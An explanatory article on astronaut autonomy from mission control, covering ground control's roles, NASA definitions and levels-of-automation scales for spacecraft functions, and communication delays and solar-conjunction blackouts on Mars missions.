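# Crew autonomy in human spaceflight: how far astronauts should be able to operate without mission control

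## What mission control does for a crew today

Crew autonomy in human spaceflight is the ability and permission of astronauts to act without mission control, the team on Earth that monitors, commands and advises a crewed spacecraft. The main practical question is who decides what to do if something breaks on the way to Mars. On the International Space Station, which has had people aboard continuously since 2000, someone on the ground nearly always decides. Controllers can talk to the crew almost without delay, supply ships bring spare parts, and a docked capsule can take people home. A crew bound for Mars would lose these things or get them too late, so it would have to take over some of the work the ground does now.

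### The people on console

Houston has been the center of American flight control since Gemini IV in 1965, according to NASA's *Mission Control, Houston*. Dempsey's *The International Space Station* (2018), written by the station's flight directors, gives the fullest account of the work there. A flight director, call sign "Flight", leads all real-time operations. The flight controllers sit in the same room, each responsible for one part of the job. Six systems keep the station running and its crew alive: power, computers, communications, thermal control, life support, and attitude control, which governs the way the station points. NASA merged several posts in 2010, so one controller now looks after both life support and the station's internal cooling. Other controllers handle spacewalks, the robotic arm or the daily timeline. The capcom, short for capsule communicator, does most of the talking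 to the crew.

Most of the activity in mission control takes place over headsets, so the room looks calm on television. A controller's display has about 20 voice channels, and one of the first skills a new controller has to learn is to follow several conversations at once and ignore them all as soon as the crew calls.

Some controllers have helpers in a back room, though since the mergers most use one only for major events. The Mission Evaluation Room supports them too. Its engineers, from NASA and its contractors, mainly Boeing, hold the design specifications and manufacturing records for the hardware. They work office hours, Monday to Friday, until there is an anomaly, meaning any unexpected behavior of the spacecraft or its systems. Then they work around the clock to gather data, find the cause and devise a fix.

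Houston shares this work with other control centers. One in Huntsville, Alabama, runs the American experiments, and centers near Munich, near Moscow and in Tsukuba, Japan, run the European, Russian and Japanese parts of the station. Most of them, like Houston, split the day into three nine-hour shifts, with an hour's overlap so that one team can brief the next. Moscow's controllers work 24-hour shifts.

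*Extreme Problem Solving II*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, reports that more than 80 experts across 22 console disciplines staff the Houston operation day and night. Its subtitle refers to four astronauts doing the jobs of 80 experts, which is a fair measure of the gap between crew and ground, but only during the day. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, by much the same team, counts 15 to 20 experts in the front room and passes 80 only by adding the support rooms during daytime operations. Fewer people work at night. The station keeps Greenwich time, so the crew's morning conference falls at about 1:30 a.m. in Houston. Dempsey writes that usually only the flight director, the core systems team and any specialists needed for the morning's tasks are on console then. Others can be called if needed.

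*Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) reports that mission control's 85 or more specialists have about 660 years of combined console experience, an average of nearly eight years each.

Mission control makes many of its decisions long before a mission day begins. A flight rule is a decision that controllers have worked out and the station's managers have approved, for use when there is no time for debate. A procedure lists the steps for one task, whether an astronaut or a controller carries it out. When something goes wrong, the flight director checks whether a rule covers the case. If none does, the flight director consults the program's management team if there is time, and otherwise acts to protect the crew and the vehicle.

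### Four kinds of help

Parisi and colleagues divide mission control's safety-critical work into direct vehicle control, crew oversight and guidance, decision making, and problem solving. A slow radio link disrupts some of these much sooner than others.

Direct control means that people on Earth send the commands that run the spacecraft. Dempsey reports that control centers around the world routinely send the station 50,000 commands a day, compared with fewer than 500 on a typical day of a Space Shuttle flight. Many of the station commands are housekeeping. For example, if an astronaut is going to repair equipment that runs hot, controllers may turn it off a few hours earlier so that it is cool enough to touch when the astronaut arrives to do the manual work.

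Crews notice oversight more than any other service mission control provides. During the working day, a camera usually runs in the American laboratory module so that controllers can follow an astronaut's progress on a task and prepare answers before questions come. They turn the cameras off in the evening and do not use them during medical checks or family calls. On a spacewalk, which can last six hours or more, controllers follow every step and work out alternatives when problems arise. Oversight is valuable because controllers can step in before a mistake happens, for example by warning an astronaut who is reaching for the wrong valve.

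Mission control makes decisions using knowledge that nobody on board has. For example, the station talks to Earth through relay satellites that also serve the Hubble Space Telescope and the Department of Defense, and NASA allots time on them first come, first served. If the station suddenly needs more time, say for an emergency spacewalk, the flight director can declare it critical and force the other users off. Those users may lose scientific data, so flight directors do this only when they must. The flight director has to weigh how badly the station needs the link against what the other users would lose, and can ask the right specialist about either within a minute.

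Mission control helps crews solve problems that the rules and procedures don't cover. During the stay of the station's first resident crew, the heaters on the large gyroscopes that hold the station's orientation were going through extreme temperature swings, and controllers could not command them. The remedy was a new control box, which a ship carried up and the crew connected to a laptop. Planners on the ground had allowed two and a half hours for reading the procedure and doing the work, and the crew took exactly that long; a later repeat took an hour and a half. Most problems are not urgent, but Parisi and colleagues count 33 station incidents from 2001 to 2019 that were unanticipated, urgent and of unknown origin, an average of 1.7 a year, with more of them in the early years. In 2013, ground teams spent days diagnosing a cooling failure that put about half of the station's equipment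 at risk of overheating.

### Why the work stayed on Earth

NASA had good reasons for this arrangement at the time, which Proud, Hart and Mrozinski trace through Apollo and the Shuttle in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*. Apollo's computers were slow and had little memory, and President Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s left no time to develop better ones. People therefore had to decide whenever a plan needed changing, and the people with the data were in Houston. The Shuttle had no public deadline, but NASA was trying hard to hold down its cost, and any change to the usual way of flying looked too expensive. Onboard computers were also still too weak to take over much of the processing.

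Weight was also a reason to keep experts on the ground, since a rocket has to lift food, water and oxygen for every additional astronaut. Apollo carried three people at a time. Its longest flight lasted 12 days, according to the table in Vera, McTigue and colleagues (2022), *NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study*. A large team on Earth could attend to every hour of such a short flight, with live measurements from the spacecraft and far more computing power than the crew had.

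Dempsey writes that Shuttle astronauts were responsible for most operations, mainly by throwing switches, while the ground followed along. This is consistent with the claim that NASA kept the decisions in Houston, because controllers still made most of the decisions when plans had to change.

NASA also moved much of the work of operating the space station to the ground, even though computers were by then far better than Apollo's. It did this to save the crew's time. Sleep, meals, planning conferences and about two and a half hours of exercise leave each astronaut only about six and a half hours for scheduled work on a working day, and each hour spent running the station is an hour lost to research. Expedition 74, one of the 2026 crews, completed more than 1,400 hours of research, according to EconoTimes' *NASA's Expedition 74 Crew Honors Earth Teams After Space Station Mission* (2026). Better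 onboard computers remove the reasons NASA had in the 1960s and 1970s for relying on the ground, but they remove the reason for ground control on the station only if they also save the crew's time.

Controllers also watch the systems through the night, so everyone on board can sleep at the same time, which a small crew could not do if its members had to take turns staying awake to watch them. The astronaut Sunita Williams, who had by then lived on the station twice, writes in Dempsey's book that "Mission Control watches our backs every night".

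Mission control also reduces the training crews need before launch. Early crews rehearsed specific jobs, but schedule changes then disrupted that preparation. NASA now teaches more general skills, such as how to replace a generic box on a spacewalk, and controllers supply the details shortly before the job. Inventory officers in Houston and their counterparts abroad also track the station's contents in a database and send up a "wanted" poster when something goes missing. A pump module more than 70 centimeters long once disappeared and was found behind a rack. With this help, station crews often do not memorize the details of their own spacecraft, because they have never needed to.

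### Spare parts and a way home

Advice from Earth is more useful when Earth can also send supplies. Engineers designed almost all of the station's hardware so that astronauts can replace a failed unit instead of repairing it on the spot. That approach depends on a steady supply of spare units. Expedition 74 alone received 29,000 pounds of cargo, EconoTimes reports. Russian and American cargo launches failed in 2014 and 2015, so the program tries to send extra supplies wherever it can. But a late part is usually delayed by only weeks or months, which the station can withstand.

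A crew can also evacuate, because the capsule that brought them up stays docked as a lifeboat throughout their stay. They can shelter in it too. In June 2026, NASA's crew waited inside a docked SpaceX capsule while Russia dealt with new air leaks in the station, as Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule* (2026) reports.

Station crews are usually said to be able to return to Earth "within hours". In January 2026, during the first medical evacuation in the station's 25 years, four astronauts splashed down in the Pacific about ten and a half hours after undocking, according to Space.com's *SpaceX Crew-11 astronauts return to Earth after 1st-ever medical evacuation of ISS*. The whole process took longer, as NASA announced the return on January 8 and set the undocking for no earlier than January 14, according to Astronomy's *NASA announces early return for ISS Crew-11*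 (2026). The situation on board had stabilized before NASA made the decision, FOX Weather's *NASA returning SpaceX Crew-11 early after astronaut medical issue* reports, so the longer timeline allowed an orderly return and was not a failure of the system.

The spacecraft meant to bring a crew home can also fail. Propulsion failures on Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024 left two astronauts on the station for more than nine months, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). They could wait because the station was stocked.

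Controllers in Houston rarely have to find a complete, permanent repair using only what is already on board. Often they only need to keep the station safe until a ship arrives, and if that fails, the crew can leave.

### At the Moon and at Mars

Mission control worked the same way on Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's new lunar program, which took four astronauts around the Moon and back in just under ten days in April 2026. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Control Team During Splashdown* (2026) shows a full team on console in Houston. A little over three hours into the flight, the crew steered the Orion spacecraft by hand while controllers monitored the test throughout (NASA, 2026). NASA had also built a new evaluation room for the mission, with places for dozens of engineers.

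Work on the lunar surface will be harder to supervise. Parisi and colleagues expect a question and its answer to take 4 to 14 seconds on Artemis missions, compared with about 3 during Apollo. They think this delay could make live oversight ineffective, because an astronaut may finish the wrong step before the correction arrives. The landing sites also have harsh lighting, there will be more equipment to maintain, and getting home takes days.

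At Mars, distance weakens all four services and the safety net. A message can take up to 22 minutes each way, and the Sun blocks communication for nearly two weeks when it comes between the planets. A crew of perhaps four would be away for roughly two to four years, with few spare parts beyond those it brought and almost no chance of turning back.

Parisi and colleagues expect mission control's services to move on board one at a time, in order of how fast each needs a reply. Piloting moves first, and Apollo astronauts already landed by hand. Step-by-step guidance follows once the communication delay reaches several seconds, and time-critical decisions follow once it reaches minutes. Diagnosing dangerous faults with unknown causes, which now occupies the most people on the ground, moves last. These thresholds are rough illustrations that no experiment has established. To find out how crews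 cope, researchers use analog missions, in which real crews simulate space missions on Earth. Parisi and colleagues had listed 92 when they published their early results and were still collecting.

Mission control would still have a lot to do for a Mars crew, because it would always have more people and expertise than the ship. Any problem that can wait for an answer should still go to Earth, and the crew would have to handle the rest.

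## What autonomy means and how its levels are measured

In spaceflight, "autonomous" can describe a spacecraft whose crew works without help from Earth, or a machine that works without help from people. The first is crew autonomy and the second is automation. Both take work away from mission control, so they are easy to confuse, but a spacecraft can have a great deal of one and almost none of the other.

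*Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions* (Hart, 2007) distinguishes autonomy from automation in two footnotes. Autonomy is the ability of a vehicle and its onboard systems to perform a function without outside support, and automation is the ability of computers to perform it without human support. Because Hart counts astronauts among the onboard systems, a vehicle is less automated when an astronaut closes a valve by hand than when software closes it, but it is just as autonomous.

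### NASA's definitions

NASA (2023) made the same distinction in NASA-STD-8719.29, its technical standard for human-rating, the agency's certification that a space system is fit to carry people. The standard defines "automated" as "automatic (as opposed to human) control of a system or operation" and "autonomous" as the "ability of a space system to perform operations independent from any Earth-based systems", without communication with mission control or real-time support from it.

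The standard's requirements follow these definitions closely. A crewed spacecraft must be able to "autonomously abort" a mission from Earth orbit, on the way to the Moon, from lunar orbit and during a lunar descent. That means getting the crew home without Earth's help, with either a pilot or a computer flying. For a launch, the wording is "automatically initiate an abort", which requires a machine to act.

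NASA has other definitions too. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) quotes one in which automation means running "a pre-planned set of instructions" and autonomy means achieving goals "while operating independently from external control". This separates machines that follow a script from machines that pursue a goal. "External" could refer to Earth or to anyone outside the machine, including the crew. Readers therefore need to check which definition of "autonomous" a NASA document uses.

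NASA's software engineers mixed the two meanings when they interpreted requirement 4.3.9 of the standard. Under that requirement, a crewed spacecraft must be able to operate autonomously every function whose loss would be catastrophic, and according to a note, keeping the crew alive must not depend on communication with Earth. An astronaut who could keep the air supply running by hand would seem to satisfy it. NASA's *HR-39*, the page on this requirement in the agency's Software Engineering Handbook, repeats the standard's definition but interprets the requirement more strictly. Functions that keep the crew alive must not depend on Earth "or crew intervention", designers should allow for a crew that is absent or incapacitated, and the spacecraft must be able to put itself into a safe state.

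On this reading, a function is autonomous only if it works without help from the crew as well as from Earth. The stricter reading is sensible, since an unconscious crew cannot restart a pump. But the two readings could lead to different spacecraft. Engineers who had only the standard could try to meet the requirement by training the crew and giving them the right controls, while those who follow the handbook also have to automate the function.

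Hart, writing about the Crew Exploration Vehicle, the capsule that became Orion, expected spacecraft to gain much of their autonomy through onboard automation because so few people would be aboard to do the work. NASA required the capsule to dock with nobody aboard, to return safely without communication with the ground, and to be operable by a single astronaut. Only the safe return requirement concerns independence from Earth. Docking with nobody aboard requires automation, and in practice so does flying with one astronaut.

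### Four cases

A docking flown by hand, out of radio contact, is hardly automated but fully autonomous in NASA's sense, because the pilot has the instruments on board and cannot ask anyone on Earth for help. NASA requires crewed spacecraft to allow flying by hand, except during the early climb through the atmosphere, when the rocket has to stay so close to its planned path that a pilot would gain nothing by steering.

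A real docking can combine control by the crew, the ground and software. When Boeing's Starliner approached the space station in June 2024, five of its thrusters failed. The astronaut Butch Wilmore took manual control, and the crew flew the capsule by hand 200 meters from the station while mission teams on the ground test-fired the thrusters and recovered four of them. Software then flew the capsule in. A timeline in Wu's 2025 NASA slide deck, *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, describes the capsule as flying "autonomously" at that point. But the approach had depended on the ground teams, who checked the systems again when the capsule was 10 meters out. By the definitions in NASA's standard, the final approach was automated, not autonomous.

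"Automated" and "autonomous" describe how a function works on a given occasion, so the same hardware can be labeled differently at different times. A launch abort is one example. The spacecraft has to monitor its rocket and start the abort by itself if it detects a coming catastrophe, since a person may not have time to react. If onboard computers do all of this, the abort is both automated and autonomous. NASA also requires that the crew and the ground each be able to start the same abort. When an astronaut starts it, the decision is autonomous but not automated, and when a controller starts it, the decision is neither. If the rocket carries a self-destruct system to protect the public, the abort must also begin automatically once the spacecraft receives the destruct command. When that command comes from the ground, the abort is automated but not autonomous.

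A station that controllers command from Earth is not autonomous, and it is mostly not automated either, because a person sends the commands. If software in Houston sent them instead, the functions it controlled would be automated but still dependent on Earth. NASA intended the station to have more onboard automation than it does. Hart reports that many of its automated functions were so difficult and costly to modify that operators disabled or bypassed them.

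An empty outpost, such as a lunar base between visits, has no crew and so no crew autonomy. NASA's standard calls for people to be able to monitor the parts of a system that a crew has left, where safety or the mission requires it, either from mission control or from wherever the crew has gone. If astronauts run the empty base by radio from lunar orbit, they work independently of Earth but with little automation, whereas the base depends on Earth if controllers in Houston do the same work. Only if both radio links fail, leaving the software to run the base, is it autonomous in the sense of being both independent of Earth and automated.

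### Scales for dividing work with a computer

These cases sort functions into yes and no, but most real functions are somewhere in between. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied the remote control of machines, published a scale in 1992 that many later researchers took as their starting point. Proud and colleagues reproduce it. Its ten levels run as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
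2. The computer lists all the possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it judges this necessary.
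10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Proud and colleagues noticed that levels 2 to 4 describe who makes the choice, while levels 5 to 9 describe how the choice becomes an action, so a single number combines two different measures. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this by dividing tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a household smoke alarm gathers information automatically but does not put out the fire.

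Proud, Hart and Mrozinski worked at NASA's Johnson Space Center on SMART, software meant to manage the flight of the Orbital Space Plane, a planned successor to the Shuttle. They needed to decide how much of each job to give to a computer, and they found no standard way to do so in the literature through 2002. They adopted four stages too, but took the names from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which Colonel John Boyd devised to describe how fighter pilots make tactical decisions. The loop includes feedback, so a decision can lead to a new observation instead of an action. It also allows for processes that run in the background. For example, a spacecraft's guidance software keeps flying the planned path until someone interrupts it, and SMART would have had to complete the whole loop only when something went wrong or seemed likely to.

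The team wrote a separate eight-level scale for each stage. The table shortens their wording, and the computer does the work described unless a cell names a human.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Gathers, filters and prioritizes data, shows none | Interprets data, does not show the result | Ranks options, does not show the result | Acts, allows no human involvement |
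| 7 | Same, but shows that the program is running | Shows the result only if it fits a programmed context | Shows a few ranked options without reasons | Acts, informs the human only if the context requires, allows override afterwards |
| 6 | Shows prioritized data | Interprets data, shows all results | Shows a few ranked options with reasons | Acts, informs the human, allows override afterwards |
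| 5 | Shows filtered data without priorities | Interprets data, with a human as backup | Ranks options, shows all results with reasons | Acts unless a human vetoes within a time that depends on the situation |
| 4 | Shows all data, highlights what is relevant | Analyzes and predicts; a human interprets | Both rank; the computer's ranking comes first | Acts unless a human vetoes within a fixed time |
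| 3 | Shows all data unfiltered; a human is the main monitor | Main source of analysis, with a human as backup; a human interprets | Both rank; the human's ranking comes first | Acts after a human approves |
| 2 | A human monitors, with the computer as backup | A human analyzes, with the computer as backup | A human ranks, with the computer as a tool | A human acts, with the computer as backup |
| 1 | A human does everything | A human does everything | A human does everything | Only a human can act |

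At levels 1 and 2 the human does the work, and at levels 3 to 5 the human and the computer share it. From level 6 upward the computer works independently, while the human sees less and less and loses the power to intervene. Proud and colleagues warn that the same level is not equivalent across columns, so a 5 under "act" has different costs and training needs from a 5 under "orient".

### How the questionnaire sets a level

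To choose a level for a particular function, Proud and colleagues wrote a questionnaire modeled on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how well an aircraft handles. The scale uses structured questions to turn a subjective judgment into a number. The version of the questionnaire for "decide" functions has 35 questions, most with five possible answers from low to high.

The first version of the questionnaire combined all the answers into one number, which the team decided hid the difference between whether people would trust a system and whether it was worth building. A clever or cheap system is no use if people do not trust it, and even one they would trust completely may not be worth building. The team split the questionnaire in two. One half produces a trust limit, the highest level of automation at which people would still trust the function. Its questions cover whether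 designers can foresee every case, whether a person could tell when the computer was wrong, and how much testing the software would need. The other half produces a cost/benefit limit, the level of automation at which the benefits most outweigh the costs. It covers the time available, the danger to the crew, the amount of code, and how dull the job would be for a person. A "high" answer favors more automation on some questions and less on others, so that people cannot easily steer the result toward the one they want.

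The designers then take the lower of the two limits. If the trust limit is lower, they can build the function at that level, or run tests and train the users until trust rises. If the cost/benefit limit is lower, they can accept that level or look for a cheaper design.

The example below rates how much to automate the ranking of emergency landing sites after an engine fails during the climb to orbit. The answers are invented, and so is the arithmetic, since Proud and colleagues did not print their weights. Each answer runs from 1 to 5, with higher numbers pointing to more automation. The real questionnaire has many more questions.

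| Invented question | Limit it feeds | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can designers foresee every case? | Trust | 3 |
| Could a person tell when the ranking was wrong? | Trust | 4 |
| Is the ranking usable without human correction? | Trust | 2 |
| Is the time too short for a person? | Cost/benefit | 5 |
| Does crew safety depend on it? | Cost/benefit | 5 |
| Is the software cheap to write and check? | Cost/benefit | 2 |

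The three trust answers average 3 and the three cost/benefit answers average 4. Subtracting 1, multiplying by 7/4 and adding 1 spreads the five-point scale evenly over the eight levels, which gives a trust limit of 4.5 and a cost/benefit limit of 6.25. The lower of the two applies, so the function belongs between levels 4 and 5 in the "decide" column. At level 4, the computer and a human both rank the sites, and the computer's ranking takes priority. At level 5, the computer ranks them alone and shows all its results and reasons.

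The low mark for human correction is based on an example in the real questionnaire. The data show that an engine will shut down in 20 seconds, and the computer picks Morón in Spain as the emergency landing site. A human knows that the failing engine will keep pushing until then and that the secondary engines will add thrust afterwards, so Zaragoza is the better choice. Twenty seconds later, the computer changes its answer to Zaragoza. If programmers made the software account for the remaining thrust and the invented mark rose from 2 to 4, the trust limit would rise to about 5.7. That is still lower than 6.25, so trust would still set the level, and cheaper software would not change it.

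### What the scores showed

The team published scores for 137 functions, ranging from 2.88 for working out the effects of a degraded system in orbit to 6.87 for commanding the engine burns that put the vehicle into orbit.

Ascent functions tended to score highest, with final scores averaging about 5.5 against 4.2 for orbit, which the authors attributed to the lack of time. They also reported that "decide" functions tended to score lowest, and explained that people have always made most of the decisions in NASA's human spaceflight, so automating them takes the biggest leap of trust. Their figures support this only in part. "Decide" functions do average lower than "orient" and "act" functions in every phase of flight, but "observe" functions average lower still in every phase except orbit, where "observe" and "decide" are almost level. Of the 30 "observe" functions, 29 score exactly 4.00, which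 looks more like a ceiling in the spreadsheet than like separate judgments. For example, watching for a reason to abort on the launch pad had a cost/benefit limit of 7.38, but its trust limit of 4.00 held its score down.

The score of 2.88 also calls for caution because cost/benefit lowered it; trust alone would have allowed 4.71. The Orbital Space Plane would have flown close to Earth, in easy radio contact with Houston, so software that diagnosed faults on board would have added little. The same software could be far more useful to a crew near Mars, and its score would presumably be higher.

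Proud and colleagues had not calibrated the tool, so a 5 from the questionnaire did not necessarily match a 5 on the scale. They recommended using the scores only to compare one function with another. Because personal bias could affect the answers, they suggested averaging over several people with the right mix of backgrounds. They also acknowledged that filling in the questionnaire for many functions was tiring. They reported getting the results they expected, such as more automation in ascent than in orbit, but this is weak support because the scores are based on the users' own expectations.

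### Objections to levels

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, calls them "counter-productive", mainly because they draw attention to the computer instead of to how the computer and its operator work together. The task force also objected that levels imply that a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission. In practice a system can be at several levels at once, because it runs some functions with a person closely involved and others without. The task force reported that developers who used levels as a roadmap had built specific functions and neglected the whole system's ability to cope with surprises.

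The task force proposed that designers consider three things instead of levels: who is using the system, from the operator of a single vehicle up to the mission commander; the phase of the mission; and the trade-offs of each design choice. For example, software that gives very precise answers in familiar situations may fail badly in unfamiliar ones.

The Proud method scores each function separately, so the objection to giving a vehicle one level does not apply to it. Proud and colleagues wrote that a system cannot be defined simply as autonomous or not. The problem may lie partly in how people read the scales. Husar and Stracener report in *Autonomous System Reference Framework and Early Design Decisions* that the Board observed that people often misread Sheridan's scale to mean that a vehicle works at one fixed level.

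The point about working together is harder to answer. In much of the eight-level table the human is a backup or a recipient of results, and no cell describes an astronaut and a computer working through a puzzling fault together. The method also fixes a level during design, although the right level may change during a flight. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues (2008) offer a more flexible approach based on the electronic procedures that crews already use. Their software lets people choose whether to run each step of a procedure by hand or automatically, so an astronaut could automate the routine steps and do a delicate one by hand.

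The planned level of autonomy may also differ from the level in flight. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) starts from the problem that designers can specify a system's level, but people who watch it work cannot measure that level, and it may turn out more or less autonomous than planned. In *Automated Autonomy Assessment System*, the contractor Cybernet describes a NASA need to measure crew autonomy along separate dimensions, such as freedom over the schedule and freedom over procedures, and expects crews to drift from whatever level mission planners set. Cybernet is describing its own project, not reporting a finding, but drift seems likely when a small crew has to adapt to events.

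An autonomy level also does not show whether a machine is ready for use. Hobbs and colleagues point out that autonomy levels usually define the roles of people and machines, while readiness levels describe how mature a technology is. They proposed a two-dimensional scale that rates readiness and trust separately, because operators can refuse to rely on a capable system or rely too much on a poor one.

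Proud and colleagues' scale divides work between humans and computers, but a function gets the same score whether the human is in the spacecraft or in Houston. A function at level 1 could be handled entirely by a controller on Earth or by an astronaut who has lost all contact with Earth. They acknowledged this limitation, the most serious one for a crew on its way to Mars, and planned to add questions about the division of work between ground and spacecraft.

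### Satellites, and a chart for crews

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes a newer scale for satellites, modeled on the car industry's levels of self-driving. At level 0 the ground makes every decision, except that the satellite can switch itself to a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 1 the satellite also keeps the ground updated with its own assessment of its situation. At level 2 it predicts risks and suggests remedies, but waits for the ground to act. At level 3 it handles its own faults without approval, but still needs approval for its mission plans. At level 4 it carries out its own plans and reports back, and at level 5 it sets its own mission goals, with only occasional checks from the ground.

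This scale makes no distinction between independence from Earth and independence from people, which works for a satellite because all the people are on Earth. It does not work with astronauts aboard, because a crew that ran every system by hand, out of contact with Earth, would need software no better than level 0. Baker and Phillips also wrote a separate set of levels for ground control stations, which rate how the work there is divided between people and software. They intended their levels mainly for explaining satellites to lawmakers and the public, and say the levels offer little help to designers.

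At higher levels of autonomy, the ground sends goals and asks for reports instead of sending detailed lists of commands. Its messages to a crew would presumably change in the same way as the crew took over more of mission control's work.

A chart in Wu's 2025 slides divides the work between mission control and the crew. It adds round-trip communication delays, labeled "notional", to the order in which Parisi and colleagues, who work on the same NASA team, expect mission control's services to move on board.

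| Round-trip delay | What mission control still does | What moves to the crew | NASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | Commanding, oversight, decision support and problem solving | Almost nothing | Today's flights in low Earth orbit |
| About 3 seconds | Oversight, decision support and problem solving | Piloting | The Apollo 11 landing |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Decision support and problem solving | Complex tasks without live guidance | An ultrasound scan with the doctor on Earth |
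| 1 to 5 minutes | Problem solving | Time-critical decisions | Restarting a critical system that shuts down unexpectedly |
| About 10 minutes | None of the four | Managing the state of the vehicle | Tracing a dangerous fault of unknown cause |

The chart covers only safety-critical work. Although it and the Proud questionnaire have different purposes, they agree on fault diagnosis, which is the last task to move away from mission control in the chart and has the lowest automation score in the questionnaire. Both rest on the judgment of NASA specialists, so the agreement is suggestive at most.

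The chart separates Earth from the spacecraft but does not divide the work on board between astronauts and software, while the Proud scale does the reverse. In the bottom row the crew would take over diagnosis, and whether that is realistic would depend on how much of the work they could leave to a computer.

NASA's successor to the Proud questionnaire, the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool, gives every function two scores. The first covers the division between Earth and spacecraft, and runs from 1, where the ground has complete authority, to 5, where the spacecraft and its crew do. The second keeps the eight levels between human and computer. In 2005 Johnson Space Center used the tool to write 21 requirements for rendezvous and docking, each stating who has the authority to decide. Hart then tested some of the tool's recommendations by building software for two planning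 tasks that controllers handled for Shuttle flights. The software worked out how late a rendezvous burn could start and judged whether the spacecraft was in the right position to begin its final approach. Hart used fuzzy logic, a method that lets a program work with vague categories such as "slightly late", and concluded that the recommended levels of automation were reasonably accurate. Hart tested only the division between human and computer, because NASA had not yet designed the ground control and the onboard displays in enough detail to make the division between Earth and spacecraft practical to prototype.

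## Communication delay and the time a fault allows

Hart could not yet prototype the division of work between Earth and spacecraft, but part of it follows from simple arithmetic. Controllers can help with a fault only if their answer reaches the crew before the fault causes harm. That depends on how far away the spacecraft is and how quickly the fault develops.

### How long a message takes

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometers per second, so the one-way delay between a spacecraft and Earth is the distance divided by that speed. A question and its answer take at least twice as long.

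| Destination | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars at its closest | 54.5 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |

*Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, lists the same delays beside distances that are ten times too large for Mars and a hundred times too large for the Moon. At the distance given for the Moon, a message would take more than two minutes. The paper also labels the farthest position of Mars "opposition", but Mars is near at opposition, when Earth is between it and the Sun. Mars is farthest at conjunction, when the Sun is between the two planets.

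A crew on a NASA mission to Mars would have a three-minute delay only on the way there and on the way back. McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, calculated the delay for four versions of a NASA reference mission that leaves Earth in 2039. On the long missions, which spend 300 to 600 days at Mars, the one-way delay is about 19 minutes on arrival, rises to 21 a few months later and falls to 15 by the time the crew leaves. On the short missions, which stay 30 to 50 days, it rises from 17 minutes to 20.

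Near the Moon, equipment can add more delay than distance does, though a few extra seconds would hardly matter at Mars. In 2023, Parisi and colleagues expected a delay of 5 to 14 seconds between a question and its answer on Artemis missions, of which light travel accounts for 2.6 seconds. They attributed the increase since Apollo to the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas for communicating with distant spacecraft. A later paper by Parisi and colleagues puts the lower end of the range at 4 seconds. In *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues (2025) give a similar range of 4 to 12 seconds but describe it as one-way, which would double the wait. The ranges are so similar that one of the groups may have mislabeled the direction.

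### Blackouts

Conjunction happens about every 26 months, and for part of it the Sun makes the radio link unreliable or cuts it off. Charged particles streaming from the Sun distort signals that pass close to it, even before the Sun's disk blocks them. Low frequencies are affected most. McBrayer and colleagues give a rule of thumb that X-band, a common frequency band for deep-space missions, becomes unreliable when Mars appears within 2.3 degrees of the Sun, and the higher-frequency Ka-band only within 1 degree.

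If the link fails within 2 degrees of the Sun, long missions lose contact for about 13 days while the crew is at Mars. Short missions lose it for 20 or 21 days, roughly two months after leaving. Satellites around Mars cannot relay messages during the blackout because they lose contact too.

Howard and Seibert estimate the communications outages at six conjunctions between 2030 and 2040 in *Lagrange-Based Options for Relay Satellites to Eliminate Earth-Mars Communications Outages*. X-band links would be out for 17 to 24 days and laser links for 60 to 78. Ka-band links would be out for fewer than 8 days each time, and not at all in 2034. The usual two-week figure is therefore a planning assumption, and a good Ka-band radio might cut the outage to a week or less.

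NASA's robots at Mars go through this regularly, and for them the blackout mostly affects commands sent from Earth. Engineers stop sending commands because a spacecraft could act on a corrupted one, according to NASA's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019). When NASA held its commands for two weeks in November 2023, it still expected to receive health reports from its Mars fleet on all but two days. The pause can come at a bad time, as when NASA planned to suspend commands from December 29, 2025 to January 16, 2026, while engineers were still trying to recover MAVEN, a malfunctioning Mars orbiter (Mars Daily, *NASA team presses MAVEN recovery before Mars solar conjunction*).

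Rovers can stay parked until the Sun stops interfering with communication, but a crew has to keep living and working. Howard and Seibert worry most about illness. They cite a NASA test case in which an astronaut's kidney stone leads to a severe infection, and treating it takes about 94 gigabytes of communication, nearly all in the first three days. They believe a blackout could make a survivable illness like this fatal. Signaling through the Sun's interference at one bit every three to six seconds is an optimistic idea, and even that would carry less than 4 kilobytes a day.

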